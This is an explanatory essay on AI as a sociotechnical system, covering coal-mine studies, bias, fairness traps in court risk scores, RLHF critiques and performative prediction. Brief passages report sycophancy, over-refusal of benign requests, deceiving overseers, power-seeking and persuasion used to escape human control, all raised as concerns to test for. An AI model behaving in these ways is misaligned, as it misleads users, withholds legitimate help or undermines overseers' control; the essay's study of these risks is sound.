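# AI as a sociotechnical system: how developers' choices shape human decisions and preferences, and are shaped by them

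## What it means to call an AI system sociotechnical

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations and technology that researchers treat as one system because its results depend on how the parts work together. Calling an artificial intelligence (AI) system sociotechnical implies that the model, the software that turns an input into a prediction or text, is only one component. The others are the company that builds it, the businesses that use it and the people who act on its output. These components also change one another over time. Developers' choices shape the model's behaviour, which shapes what people decide and perhaps what they want. Those decisions produce new data, which inform the developers' next choices.

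Suppose a company sells a writing assistant that drafts emails. Users see two drafts and pick one, and the company trains the assistant to produce more drafts like the ones they pick. This is the developer's choice; another company might have asked professional editors instead. If users tend to pick drafts that sound warm and confident, the assistant's drafts become warmer and more confident. Some users stop rewriting the drafts before sending them, some begin to find their own plainer sentences rude, and colleagues who read these emails all day come to expect the style. A year later, the company sees that approval has gone up and decides to rely on it more heavily. But by then the emails have influenced users' taste, so the company can't tell from their picks alone whether the drafts got better or users got used to them.

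*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle of this kind for recommender systems, which suggest videos, products or driving routes and which the paper defines broadly enough to include chatbots. Its review of the research found only a handful of studies of the feedback itself. The usual datasets record what users chose but not the recommendations they saw first, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their systems. Most of the evidence therefore covers single links in the cycle, and a case for the whole cycle has to combine findings from different systems and different people.

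### The coal mines

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining that predates its use for AI. In 1949, soon after Britain nationalised its coal industry, researchers from the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for the study of groups and organisations, began fieldwork in the mines. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that productivity lagged behind mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20 percent, and men were leaving for the factories. Eric Trist and his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published their account of these problems in 1951.

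They studied the "longwall" method of coal mining. When coal was dug by hand, a small team worked a short stretch and did the whole job. Machinery made it possible to work one very long face instead, and managers divided the labour between shifts: one cut under the coal, another shovelled it out, and another moved the equipment forward. Each man had a single task. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast guide to the 1951 paper, this broke up the bonds that the old teams had relied on, and low morale, infighting and blame between groups followed. Supervisors now had to coordinate the sequence from outside, and Trist describes their control as coercive.

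Bamforth had also found that miners in a new seam at his old colliery had gone back to self-managing groups that swapped jobs and shifts, using modern equipment. The regional coal board disliked the idea and said such groups could never work on a longwall. It stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the paper.

*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, first published in 1963, compared two longwalls in the same seam of the Durham coalfield, at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. The men who cut the coal were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving some for the shovellers to dig out. The shovellers were paid by the ton and set the roof supports with little thought for whoever had to move them. A quarter of all working time went on extra work that one group had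 made for another. On the other longwall, 41 men shared all the tasks and one pay packet, and this extra work almost vanished. Absence was 8.2 percent of shifts on the shared longwall and 20.0 percent on the divided one. After allowing for differences in the coal and the haulage, the researchers put output at 95 percent of what the shared longwall could have yielded, and 78 percent for the divided one.

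This is good evidence that the machinery did not settle the result. It is weaker evidence about what did. Pay, job rotation and supervision all differed at once, and the men on the shared face had chosen their own team. Trist and colleagues also warn that one pair of faces can establish the direction of the effect but not its size. (Trist's later summary of the Durham work is less guarded: output 25 percent higher, on faces alike in everything except work organisation.)

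The Tavistock group concluded from these studies that a workplace had a social system and a technical one, and that both its economic performance and its workers' satisfaction depended on the fit between them. This conclusion gave the field its name. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) gives the corresponding design goal as "joint optimization", which means that designers should work on the social and technical parts together and give them equal weight wherever possible. Enid Mumford brought the approach to office computing, where from the 1970s clerical staff helped design the systems they were about to use. Interest faded in the cost-cutting decades that followed. A manager could accept that results depend on the fit between the two systems and still care only about output, because giving workers' needs equal weight is a value rather than a claim about how workplaces function.

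Trist extended the concept beyond the workplace to communication media whose technical character affects everyone who uses them. An AI model with millions of users is more like these media than like mining machinery. It differs from both in that its developer can retrain it on users' responses, whereas a coal-cutting machine stays the same however miners respond to it.

### How developers' choices get into a model

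That rebuilding happens through training. A model contains numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. The *data* are the examples the developer trains the model on, such as web pages, books or logs of past use. Training also needs an *objective*, a quantity to raise or lower. For a language model's main training run, this is usually the error in predicting the next fragment of text. The training program runs the model on some text, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

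The resulting model is good at continuing text, but that doesn't make it a useful assistant. Developers therefore add *post-training*, a stage that shapes how the model answers. They may use example answers written by people, or *preference data*, which record which of several outputs people preferred, as the email assistant's log of picks does. Procedures such as supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can use this material to update the model's weights.

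"Weight" has a second, everyday sense that causes confusion: the importance someone gives to a thing. For that sense the word here is *weighting*. Developers set weightings whenever they decide how much one source of data, one group of users or one goal should count. Say that the email company scores drafts on approval and on accuracy, each out of ten, and trains the assistant towards a combined score:

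combined score = *a* × approval + *b* × accuracy

The numbers *a* and *b* are the weightings given to approval and accuracy. Draft A, which flatters the recipient but gets a date wrong, scores 9 for approval and 5 for accuracy. Draft B, which is correct but a little dry, scores 6 and 9. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, A wins by 8.2 to 6.6. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6, B wins by 7.8 to 6.6. Only the company's view of what matters has changed, not the drafts or the raters, so training will push the assistant's weights in a different direction.

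The two senses also matter for anyone trying to inspect a model from outside. If a company publishes a model's weights, others can copy the model, run it and train it further. But the published file doesn't list the weightings used in training, such as whether approval counted four times as much as accuracy. To learn those, an outsider needs the developer's records.

### Three sources of bias

If a model treats some people worse than others, it helps to know where in this process the problem began. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) offers a way to sort the possibilities. "Bias" can mean a systematic deviation from any standard, so each use has to name its standard. The paper uses fairness, and defines a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain people in favour of others. The discrimination must be both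 systematic and unfair, so a program that makes the same harmless mistake every day is not biased in this sense, and neither is one that treats a single customer unfairly through a random fault.

*Pre-existing bias* comes from society or from individuals and enters the system through its design. For example, a client might write racial prejudice into the specifications for loan-approval software. *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the technology or from how designers solve technical problems. In a hypothetical database that matches organ donors with patients, if doctors tend to choose from the first screen of names, patients on later screens are less likely to be chosen, though nobody intended it. *Emergent bias* appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers assumed. For example, a cash machine that relies on written instructions would disadvantage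 many people if a bank installed it in a neighbourhood where many cannot read.

The email assistant could show all of these. Its training text may contain more deferential letters from women than from men. A length limit may cut off explanations that some kinds of request need. A warm tone that suited the office workers who tested the assistant may lose a job applicant an interview in a country where such warmth seems insincere. Examining the weights alone would not reveal this last problem, because it depends on a recipient the developer never considered.

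The scheme is harder to apply to a system that retrains. Suppose people in an office pick up the assistant's tone, and the company then collects their emails as training data. The emergent bias is now in the data, where it looks just like pre-existing bias. Investigators can still use the categories to decide where to look, but in a loop like this the same bias can belong to different categories at different times.

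### Decisions, opinions and preferences

The second link of the loop, from the model to people, covers three effects that researchers measure in different ways. A *decision* is what someone does on a particular occasion, such as when a manager sends a draft that the assistant proposed. An *opinion* is what someone believes to be true or right. The manager's opinion has changed if, after reading a dozen drafts in favour of office attendance, they now agree that remote work harms productivity. A *preference* is a more lasting ranking of what someone wants. The manager's preference has changed if they come to like the assistant's style better than their old one and would choose it even with the assistant switched off.

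Decisions, opinions and preferences can change separately. The manager may send the draft because it is late on a Friday, with no change in opinion or preference. Someone can also change their mind about a fact, act differently as a result, and still want what they wanted before. To show an effect on decisions, an experimenter can compare people who saw the system's output with people who did not. Showing an effect on opinions requires survey answers, ideally from before and after exposure. Effects on preferences are the hardest to show, because the researcher has to offer the same options with the same information, usually more than once and some time after the exposure, and rule out habit and convenience as explanations. *Preference drift*, a change in what people want that results from exposure to a system's outputs, is therefore a much stronger finding than a change in what they clicked.

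Writers on the subject switch easily between decisions and preferences. Pedreschi and colleagues say in their abstract that AI models shape users' "preferences", but in the body of the paper they describe the same step of the loop as an influence on users' "choices". Most of the data they discuss could support only the claim about choices. The vocabulary of training adds to the confusion, since "preference data" are records of decisions. A user who picks the first draft to save time leaves the same log entry as a user who loved it.

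### A weak claim and a strong claim

People who call AI sociotechnical may be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that context affects outcomes, so the same model can do good in one setting and harm in another. The Durham longwalls are an example from another technology, and the cash machine is a simpler one. If the weak claim is right, testing a model's outputs is not enough to predict what will happen once people use it, and engineers who leave the setting out of their analysis fall into what some critics call abstraction traps.

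The strong claim that a model has no safety properties apart from its context has some merit. The same persuasive letter asking for money may be a charity appeal or a fraud, depending on who sends it and why. Even a laboratory test supplies a context through its choice of prompts and its definition of harm.

The model still has properties worth measuring. Glass on a shelf is fragile even before anything knocks it. In the same way, a model that flatters nearly every kind of user has a tendency that its developer can measure, and reduce, before selling it to anyone. The objection does show that anyone who calls a model "safe" needs to specify for which uses, with which users and under what supervision. The Tavistock researchers also treated technology as having properties of its own. Trist quotes his colleague Fred Emery's view that it plays a major role in how far an enterprise can regulate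 itself.

The loop requires only the weak claim and is hard to reconcile with the strong one. It starts with developers' choices of data, objectives and weightings, which change how a model behaves. There would be little reason to study those choices if their effects on the model did not last from one setting to the next.

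## Arguments for and against judging AI together with its users and institutions

Much of the case for judging an AI system together with its users rests on conceptual argument. Such an argument can show that one claim does not follow from another, and a single counterexample, even an invented one, is enough. For example, a company might infer that a court will treat two groups of defendants alike because its software does. One imaginable court that treats the groups differently, even though the software treats them alike, refutes the inference. Establishing how often real courts fail in this way, and how badly, requires observation and experiment.

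### Five traps and a court's risk score

Computer scientists use "abstraction" to mean describing part of a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps that researchers can fall into when they try to make software fair while ignoring its social setting. Its running example is a pretrial risk score, a software estimate of how likely an arrested person is to miss a court hearing. A judge sees the score, then releases the person, sets bail or orders detention.

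The *framing trap* is to assess fairness while leaving out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose software recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in both group A and group B. If judges overrule 10 of those 30 recommendations in group A but only 2 in group B, the court detains 20 of every 100 defendants in group A and 28 of every 100 in group B. An assessment that compared only the software's recommendation rates would miss this difference.

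The *portability trap* is the mistake of moving a tool to a new setting and assuming that it will work as before. A missed court hearing may suggest that someone is avoiding the court in a city with night buses, but in a rural county it may mean that they have no car. The developer can retrain the software on the rural county's records, but this adjusts only the statistics, not what a missed hearing means there.

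The *formalism trap* is to treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of a word such as "fair". A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score, illustrates it. Journalists at ProPublica objected that the score's error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each. Both can be true at once, as an invented example with 100 people in each group shows:

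| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would miss a hearing | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| People who would attend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |
| High-risk labels that are correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

A high-risk label is correct equally often in both groups, and the software flags the same share of people who would miss a hearing. But people in group A who would have attended are four times as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk as those in the other group. As long as the groups miss hearings at different rates, no useful score can equalise all three percentages unless it never wrongly labels someone who would attend.

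Arithmetic can be used to show this conflict, but not to decide which percentage matters most. Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice must depend on the setting. A false alarm in court can put someone in jail, whereas an employer who interviews a weak candidate loses an hour. They add that fairness often depends on procedure. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, so counting outcomes isn't enough to distinguish the two.

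The trade-off is also less fixed than it looks in the table. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) argues that people can often improve on a model's formal trade-offs when they also consider the setting in which it is used. For instance, a court could send reminders or pay bus fares. If fewer people in group A then missed their hearings, the gap in false alarms would narrow without any change in the standard of accuracy.

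The *ripple effect trap* is forgetting that a new tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion, and their habits may change once they see scores every day. Defendants may adapt too. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how many of a person's friends have been arrested, and defendants can easily guess which answer helps them. When judges use risk scores for sentencing, a score for dangerousness may draw their attention away from aims that aren't scored, such as rehabilitation.

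The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the answer must involve technology. A court that wants to detain fewer people before trial could simply presume release for anyone charged with a non-violent crime. Selbst and colleagues suggest working through the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. They accept that the law sometimes requires a risk score, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing.

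Some of these arguments are better supported than others. The framing and formalism traps can be demonstrated with little more than arithmetic. The claims about portability and ripple effects concern what may happen, and only data from courts can show whether judges defer to the software, resist it or carry on as before. Selbst and colleagues also go further than their examples justify when they call it a category error to apply "fairness" to technology apart from its setting. The software's equal rate of detention recommendations for both groups is a useful fact about the software, though it would be a mistake to report it as a fact about the court.

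### Whether so wide a frame can predict anything

If judges, buses, defendants' friends and local politics all belong in the analysis, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the sociotechnical framework. An analyst can find a social cause for any failure and credit any success to a good fit between people and machine, so the framework does not predict which will occur.

Selbst and colleagues concede part of this. They write that including the entire network of people and things would throw away the benefits of abstraction, so they recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one. For the court, these could be the software and the judges' response to it. This narrower frame yields a testable prediction that different judges using the same software with similar defendants will have different detention rates. If the rates don't differ, the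 framing trap causes no error in that court.

Fieldwork can make the framework more specific. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) criticises accounts that blame either designers for misunderstanding people or technology for being too rigid for human work, because both neglect what users do. Reinmund spent over 100 hours observing a programme in England that used machine learning to help prevent falls among older adults. The team then reviewed 22 long-running studies of similar tools, held workshops with practitioners, and identified eleven problems.

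Many of the examples are ordinary problems. One hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test while introducing a warning system, so the system's inputs no longer had the expected scale. Elsewhere, clinicians rarely saw software-generated patient histories because overworked nurses could not print and deliver them. Child-welfare workers relied on a score selectively when it predicted long-term risk but they were worried about immediate danger. A hospital or agency could check for each of these problems before buying a system.

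However, the list does not include frequencies, and it comes from problems that somebody had already noticed. Participants who assessed a related method in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) recognised the same limit in preset categories, which can't guarantee that anyone will find an unknown hazard. Studies are also hard to compare, so *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) proposes a repeatable way of turning real uses into test scenarios.

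Accidents are another source of evidence. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that investigators look for harmful relationships between parts that seem sound on their own, such as a recommender system and its users. It also proposes that developers set up monitoring in advance, because missing records can't be recovered after an accident. Its fourteen authors include alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human values, as well as philosophers and social scientists. The agenda grew out of discussions in 2023 between camps with a history of conflict. It contains proposals rather than results, but good accident records would answer the charge of emptiness, since they could show that a proposed social explanation was wrong.

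### Who decides what "safe" means

Even a well-chosen frame leaves open what the people inside it should aim for. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that words such as "safe" have no sharp boundary, so somebody has to draw one. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To establish that an AI system is safe, people need a definition of "safe" for that system.
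2. The word is vague, because people share no categories that settle every case.
3. Mathematics alone cannot remove the vagueness.
4. So someone must choose where the line goes, and the people whom the system affects will disagree about it.
5. Therefore developers should make the choice openly, give those people a way to object, and answer for the result.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The usual illustration of the second is a heap of sand. If someone takes away one grain at a time, no single removal seems to turn the heap into something else. Similarly, a court that tolerates one wrongful detention in 1,000 would struggle to explain why one in 999 is too many. But there are still clear cases on either side of a vague border. A million grains make a heap, and software that picked people for jail at random would be unacceptable by anyone's definition. The premise is therefore a reason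 to deliberate only about borderline cases.

Researchers lack shared definitions. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on language technology. Annotators labelled the behaviour each paper aimed to produce, and the most common label was "underspecified". They worked from titles and abstracts, so some papers may have been clearer in the full text, but closer reading also found that researchers often left unclear which norms they meant and whose. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, several speakers at a Stanford workshop for safety and fairness researchers stressed that even "alignment" has no agreed definition. However, researchers can fix an omission by adding a definition, whereas the argument requires a vagueness that better definitions won't remove.

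The third premise is the most contested, because philosophers disagree about where vagueness comes from. Some hold that a sharp boundary exists but people don't know where it is. Others hold that no such boundary exists, or that it lies wherever a community of speakers agrees to put it. Anyone who believes in a hidden boundary can reject the premise, since enough data about human preferences might reveal it. Dobbe and colleagues reply that human behaviour is sometimes hard to observe, and that observing more of it raises concerns about surveillance and manipulation. This shows that the boundary is difficult to learn, but not that there is nothing to learn. The conclusion doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because a court needs a threshold when it starts using a score, even if a perfect one exists that nobody has found.

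Dobbe and colleagues describe the choice itself using the philosopher Ruth Chang's notion of *parity*. Two options are on a par when they matter to a similar degree but in such different ways that neither is better and they are not equal. A court might have to choose between a more accurate score that nobody can explain and a simpler one that a defence lawyer can challenge. If the two were exactly equal in value, one extra percentage point of accuracy would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. Chang had one person's choice in mind, and the paper extends the idea to groups with unequal power. The difficulty of a group's choice can often be explained more simply by its members wanting different things, as a prosecutor and a defendant do.

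The final step needs a premise unrelated to vagueness, because although someone must choose, a company or an expert agency could do so in private. Dobbe and colleagues rely on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's democratic ideal, in which dissent is how a society learns that a rule needs changing. Curtis and colleagues add the practical reason that members of a group are more likely than outsiders to know how a technology will affect them. The argument is most persuasive where people can't leave. A defendant can't switch to a rival court the way a customer can delete an app, so a chance to contest the score matters more to the defendant.

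### "Helpful, harmless and honest"

Chatbot developers face this problem on a larger scale because they must decide what counts as a good answer for almost any user. Many train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, goals that researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2021. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from preference data to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores more highly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account of the method, calls its definition of an aligned assistant pragmatic, and the team mostly let paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit".

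Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, object to each goal in turn:

- *Harmless*: choosing the less harmful of two answers leaves open whether either is acceptable. Raters also judge the text in isolation, while many harms depend on who reads it and what they do next.
- *Honest*: a language model cannot inspect its own confidence, so training may only teach it to add phrases such as "I'm not sure".
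- *Helpful*: developers often equate helpfulness with doing what the user asked, when a good adviser would sometimes question the request.

The objection about honesty is the least convincing, because developers can test a model's stated confidence without knowing what access it has to its own internal states. They can check whether about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right.

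The conflicts between the goals are harder to dismiss. A model that helps with every request will help with harmful ones, while one that avoids every risk may refuse to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process or to tell a story about a transgender person. Refusing to tell the story may itself do harm by treating transgender people as unmentionable. Friendliness also conflicts with honesty, because "I'm sorry" makes a chatbot more pleasant to use but implies feelings that, according to the paper, current models lack. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their views, so training on their approval encourages sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also question whose preferences this approval reflects, since raters may come from many countries but have reason to guess what their mostly Western employers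 want.

The 2024 preprint of this paper, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, called such conflicts "contradictions", while the published abstract calls them "tensions". "Tensions" is more accurate because contradictory goals cannot all be satisfied, whereas a developer can pursue goals in tension by deciding how much each should count, as the email company did with approval and accuracy.

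A defender of RLHF could accept all of this and reply that every chatbot embodies value judgements, including one that refuses nothing, so showing that a developer made such a judgement does not show that the developer judged badly. This objection is correct. RLHF's supporters have also been more modest than the critique may suggest. The 2021 proposal warned that its criteria were partly subjective and that whoever deployed a model would have to take responsibility for them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a review by alignment researchers, accepts that some of the problems are fundamental and cites *Hard Choices* on the need to confront who controls the basic decisions.

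A critic who wants to show that a value-laden system is wrong needs a standard and a way to test the system against it. Curtis and colleagues propose several tests for reward models. If a developer designs one to favour honesty, testers can check whether it scores honest answers higher. They can also reword an answer without changing its meaning and see whether the score stays the same. Outsiders can look for faults in a chatbot they can use, but a company may keep its reward model private and reuse it to train other chatbots. Testing a reward model can show that a developer missed its own goal, but not whether the goal was good. Curtis and colleagues accept that no formal method of combining preferences can determine who should have a say or how to measure what people want.

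### Hazards that testers can find in the model

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also argue that safety researchers should resist describing the most advanced models as having inherently "dangerous capabilities". In their view, calling flawed models the "frontier" makes them seem normal and helps companies appear safer than they are. They prefer smaller models with limited purposes. Their argument draws on what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility": software has so few physical limits that people can build systems whose proper behaviour nobody can fully specify. This is a good reason to prefer a narrow tool where one will do the job. The paper does not show that many narrow tools would be safer overall than one general model, or that users would accept them.

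The case for judging AI together with its users and institutions is a poor reason to stop testing models for dangerous capabilities. A model's ability to break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon does not depend on what its current users want. Developers can test for such abilities in a laboratory, and should do so before release, because nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them. They should also test for deception, since a survey of satisfied customers may never reveal that a model misleads the people who oversee it. An evaluator who insisted on seeing the full social context first might discover these dangers only after people had been harmed.

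Curtis and colleagues accept the need for tests of the model alone. They recommend evaluating the most capable models for deception and power-seeking, and for the ability to manipulate people, carry out cyberattacks and spread copies of themselves. A sociotechnical approach can therefore include such tests while still holding that context affects outcomes. A test can establish that a model is able to write working attack code, but the damage depends on who gets access and how well the targets have protected themselves. Test results also protect people only if an institution acts on them, so they call for outside audits and for policies that make release decisions depend on the results.

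Alignment researchers and social scientists both worry about AI's ability to persuade. An alignment researcher may fear that a model could use persuasion to escape human control, while a social scientist may fear that it could spread misinformation. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still struggle to define manipulation and to say when influence becomes wrongful. Even just measuring persuasion requires more than the model's text, because a text is persuasive only if it changes somebody's mind.

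## Mathematical models of predictions that change outcomes

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because people would act on any forecast they trusted and so change the result. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate the argument with a graph drawn in a square. The forecast runs along the bottom edge and the outcome it causes up the side, both from 0 to 1. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, the outcomes form an unbroken line from the left edge to the right. That line must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

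This argument does not show whether a forecaster would ever find the correct forecast, or whether people would be better off with a different one. A recent branch of machine learning studies both questions for models that developers retrain. Researchers can use mathematics to follow the feedback loop through any number of rounds, which is hard to do in an experiment, but they first have to assume how people respond.

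### Data that depend on the model

The standard theory of training assumes that data come from a source that the model doesn't affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, drop this assumption. A *performative prediction* is one that changes the outcome it predicts once people act on it. Their framework uses *θ* for the model's weights and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys the model, meaning which cases turn up and how often each outcome follows. *D* covers everything that happens in between, such as a bank setting interest rates or drivers changing route. The *loss* is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Three definitions follow:

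- The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on *D*(*θ*), the data that it brings about itself.
- A model is at a *stable point* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model brings about. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is at an *optimal point* if its performative risk is the lowest of any model's, when each is judged on its own data.

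A developer can check stability by collecting current data, retraining and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to check, because current data don't show what would have happened under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to change the model.

### A lender that raises its own default rate

Suppose a lender predicts the share of a group of borrowers who will default, and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. The extra interest makes repayment harder. If the lender predicts a default rate *t*, the true rate is

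true rate = 0.30 + 0.20*t*

The first model learns from old records, when nobody paid extra interest and 30 percent defaulted. The lender then retrains on the results of each model in turn:

| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.360 |
| Second | 0.360 | 0.372 |
| Third | 0.372 | 0.3744 |
| Fourth | 0.3744 | 0.37488 |
| Stable point | 0.375 | 0.375 |

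The first model looks poor because it predicts 300 defaults per 1,000 borrowers and 360 occur. After a few rounds, the predictions are almost perfect. But the extra interest causes 75 of the 375 defaults at the stable point, or one in five. The lender can't tell this from its records, because every borrower in them paid the higher rate. To find out, it would have to offer the old rate to some randomly chosen borrowers, only 30 percent of whom would default.

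The stable point isn't optimal either. Count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, and let the loss be the squared difference between the outcome and *t*. If a share *p* of borrowers default, the average loss is *p*(1 − *t*)² + (1 − *p*)*t*². Putting in *p* = 0.30 + 0.20*t* gives

performative risk = 0.30 − 0.40*t* + 0.60*t*²

which is lowest at *t* = 0.333. The lender would then predict 33.3 percent while 36.7 percent default, yet the average loss would be 0.2333, slightly below the 0.2344 at the stable point. Yes-or-no outcomes are hardest to predict when the chances are even. A lower prediction brings down the interest and moves the default rate further from 50 percent, and this gain outweighs the cost of predicting too low. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk: *learning*, which fits the model to the world as it is, and *steering*, which moves the world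 to where prediction is easier.

In this case steering happens to help borrowers, but it would hurt them in a riskier group with a true default rate of 0.60 + 0.20*t. The stable prediction there is 0.75, while the optimal one is 0.833, which raises the actual default rate from 75 to 76.7 percent because outcomes become easier to predict as the default rate approaches 100 percent. The optimal prediction minimizes only prediction error, so a lender that cares about borrowers has to include their defaults in the objective.

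A simpler remedy is to predict default risk separately for each interest rate, as suggested in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026). The lender could then see that 30 percent of this group would default without the extra interest, and decide whether charging it is worthwhile. Applicants could still change their finances to look safer to the model, which is harder to fix, according to the survey.

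### Accuracy after deployment

Loops like the lender's are *self-fulfilling*, because acting on a prediction makes the outcome more likely. In *self-negating* loops, acting on it makes the outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and gives high-risk patients extra care. Suppose the readmission rate is 0.30 − 0.20*t*, where *t* is the predicted rate. Repeated retraining then gives predictions of 0.300, 0.240, 0.252 and 0.2496, which settle at 0.25. Anyone who mistook 25 percent for the patients' risk without extra care might cancel that care as unnecessary, and readmissions would go back up to 30 percent.

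The two stable models look equally accurate, although one has caused harm and the other has prevented it. In a medical example from Fybish and Susnjak, a survival model leads doctors to give aggressive treatment to patients with slow-growing tumours ahead of those with fast-growing ones. Patients with fast-growing tumours may then die sooner, as predicted, even if the treatment would have helped them.

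van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a harmful model of this kind can have good *discrimination* both before and after deployment. That is, it can still rank patients who have the outcome above those who don't. They also examine *calibration*, which requires that about 30 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent have the outcome. If a model is well calibrated on the old data and remains so after deployment, either it hasn't changed how doctors treat patients or it has changed treatment only where this makes no difference. Such a model is no use for treatment decisions. A hospital that sees calibration slip after deployment therefore shouldn't assume that the model has failed, since successful treatment would have the same effect. It needs to compare patients' outcomes with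 what would have happened without the model.

### When retraining settles down

The lender's predictions settled quickly because borrowers responded only weakly to them. Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem states how weak the response must be, using three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If the lender's prediction rises by 0.10, the default rate rises by 0.02, so ε = 0.2.
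- *Smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes. A low β means that no small change in the data can give training a very different direction.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a higher γ means steeper sides.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If the model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, this shifts its minimum by at most εβ/γ. When that ratio is below 1, each retraining moves the model less than the one before. For the lender's squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the distance shrinks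 to a fifth each time, from 0.075 to 0.015 to 0.003.

With a stronger response, the corrections can grow instead. If a lender's borrowers default at a rate of 0.05 + 1.20*t*, up to a maximum of 1, retraining gives predictions of 5 percent, 11 percent, 18 percent and 27 percent. The predictions keep rising until the model predicts that everyone will default, and everyone does. For each of the three conditions, Perdomo and colleagues construct an example in which that condition fails and retraining never settles. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle when a condition fails, though in some systems it may still settle.

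A second theorem limits the distance between stable and optimal points when people respond weakly and the loss is well behaved. For the lender, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.2, and the actual gap is about 0.04. But Fybish and Susnjak note that without such conditions, a stable point can have the highest performative risk of any model. A developer who sees retraining settle has therefore learned little about whether the result is good.

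### Cut-offs and lotteries

The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that people respond gradually, because many institutions act on a cut-off. Schools, for example, often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level, so a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets that help.

Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50 percent and, as an extreme case, that students graduate if they get help and fail if they don't. If the model predicts 0 percent for everyone, they all get help and graduate. The retrained model then predicts 100 percent, so nobody gets help and everyone fails. The next model predicts 0 percent again. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematics to show that a stable point may not exist, in which case retraining can never reach one.

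Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They prove that a suitable mixture of models is stable however people respond. The developer can build this mixture from the successive models of any *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss over time comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent and other common training methods are no-regret under standard conditions. In the school example, the mixture could predict 49 percent half the time and 51 percent the other half. Half the students would then get help and graduate, and no single prediction would do much better on the resulting data than the mixture. But every student needs help, and the school would in effect be choosing by lottery which half goes without it.

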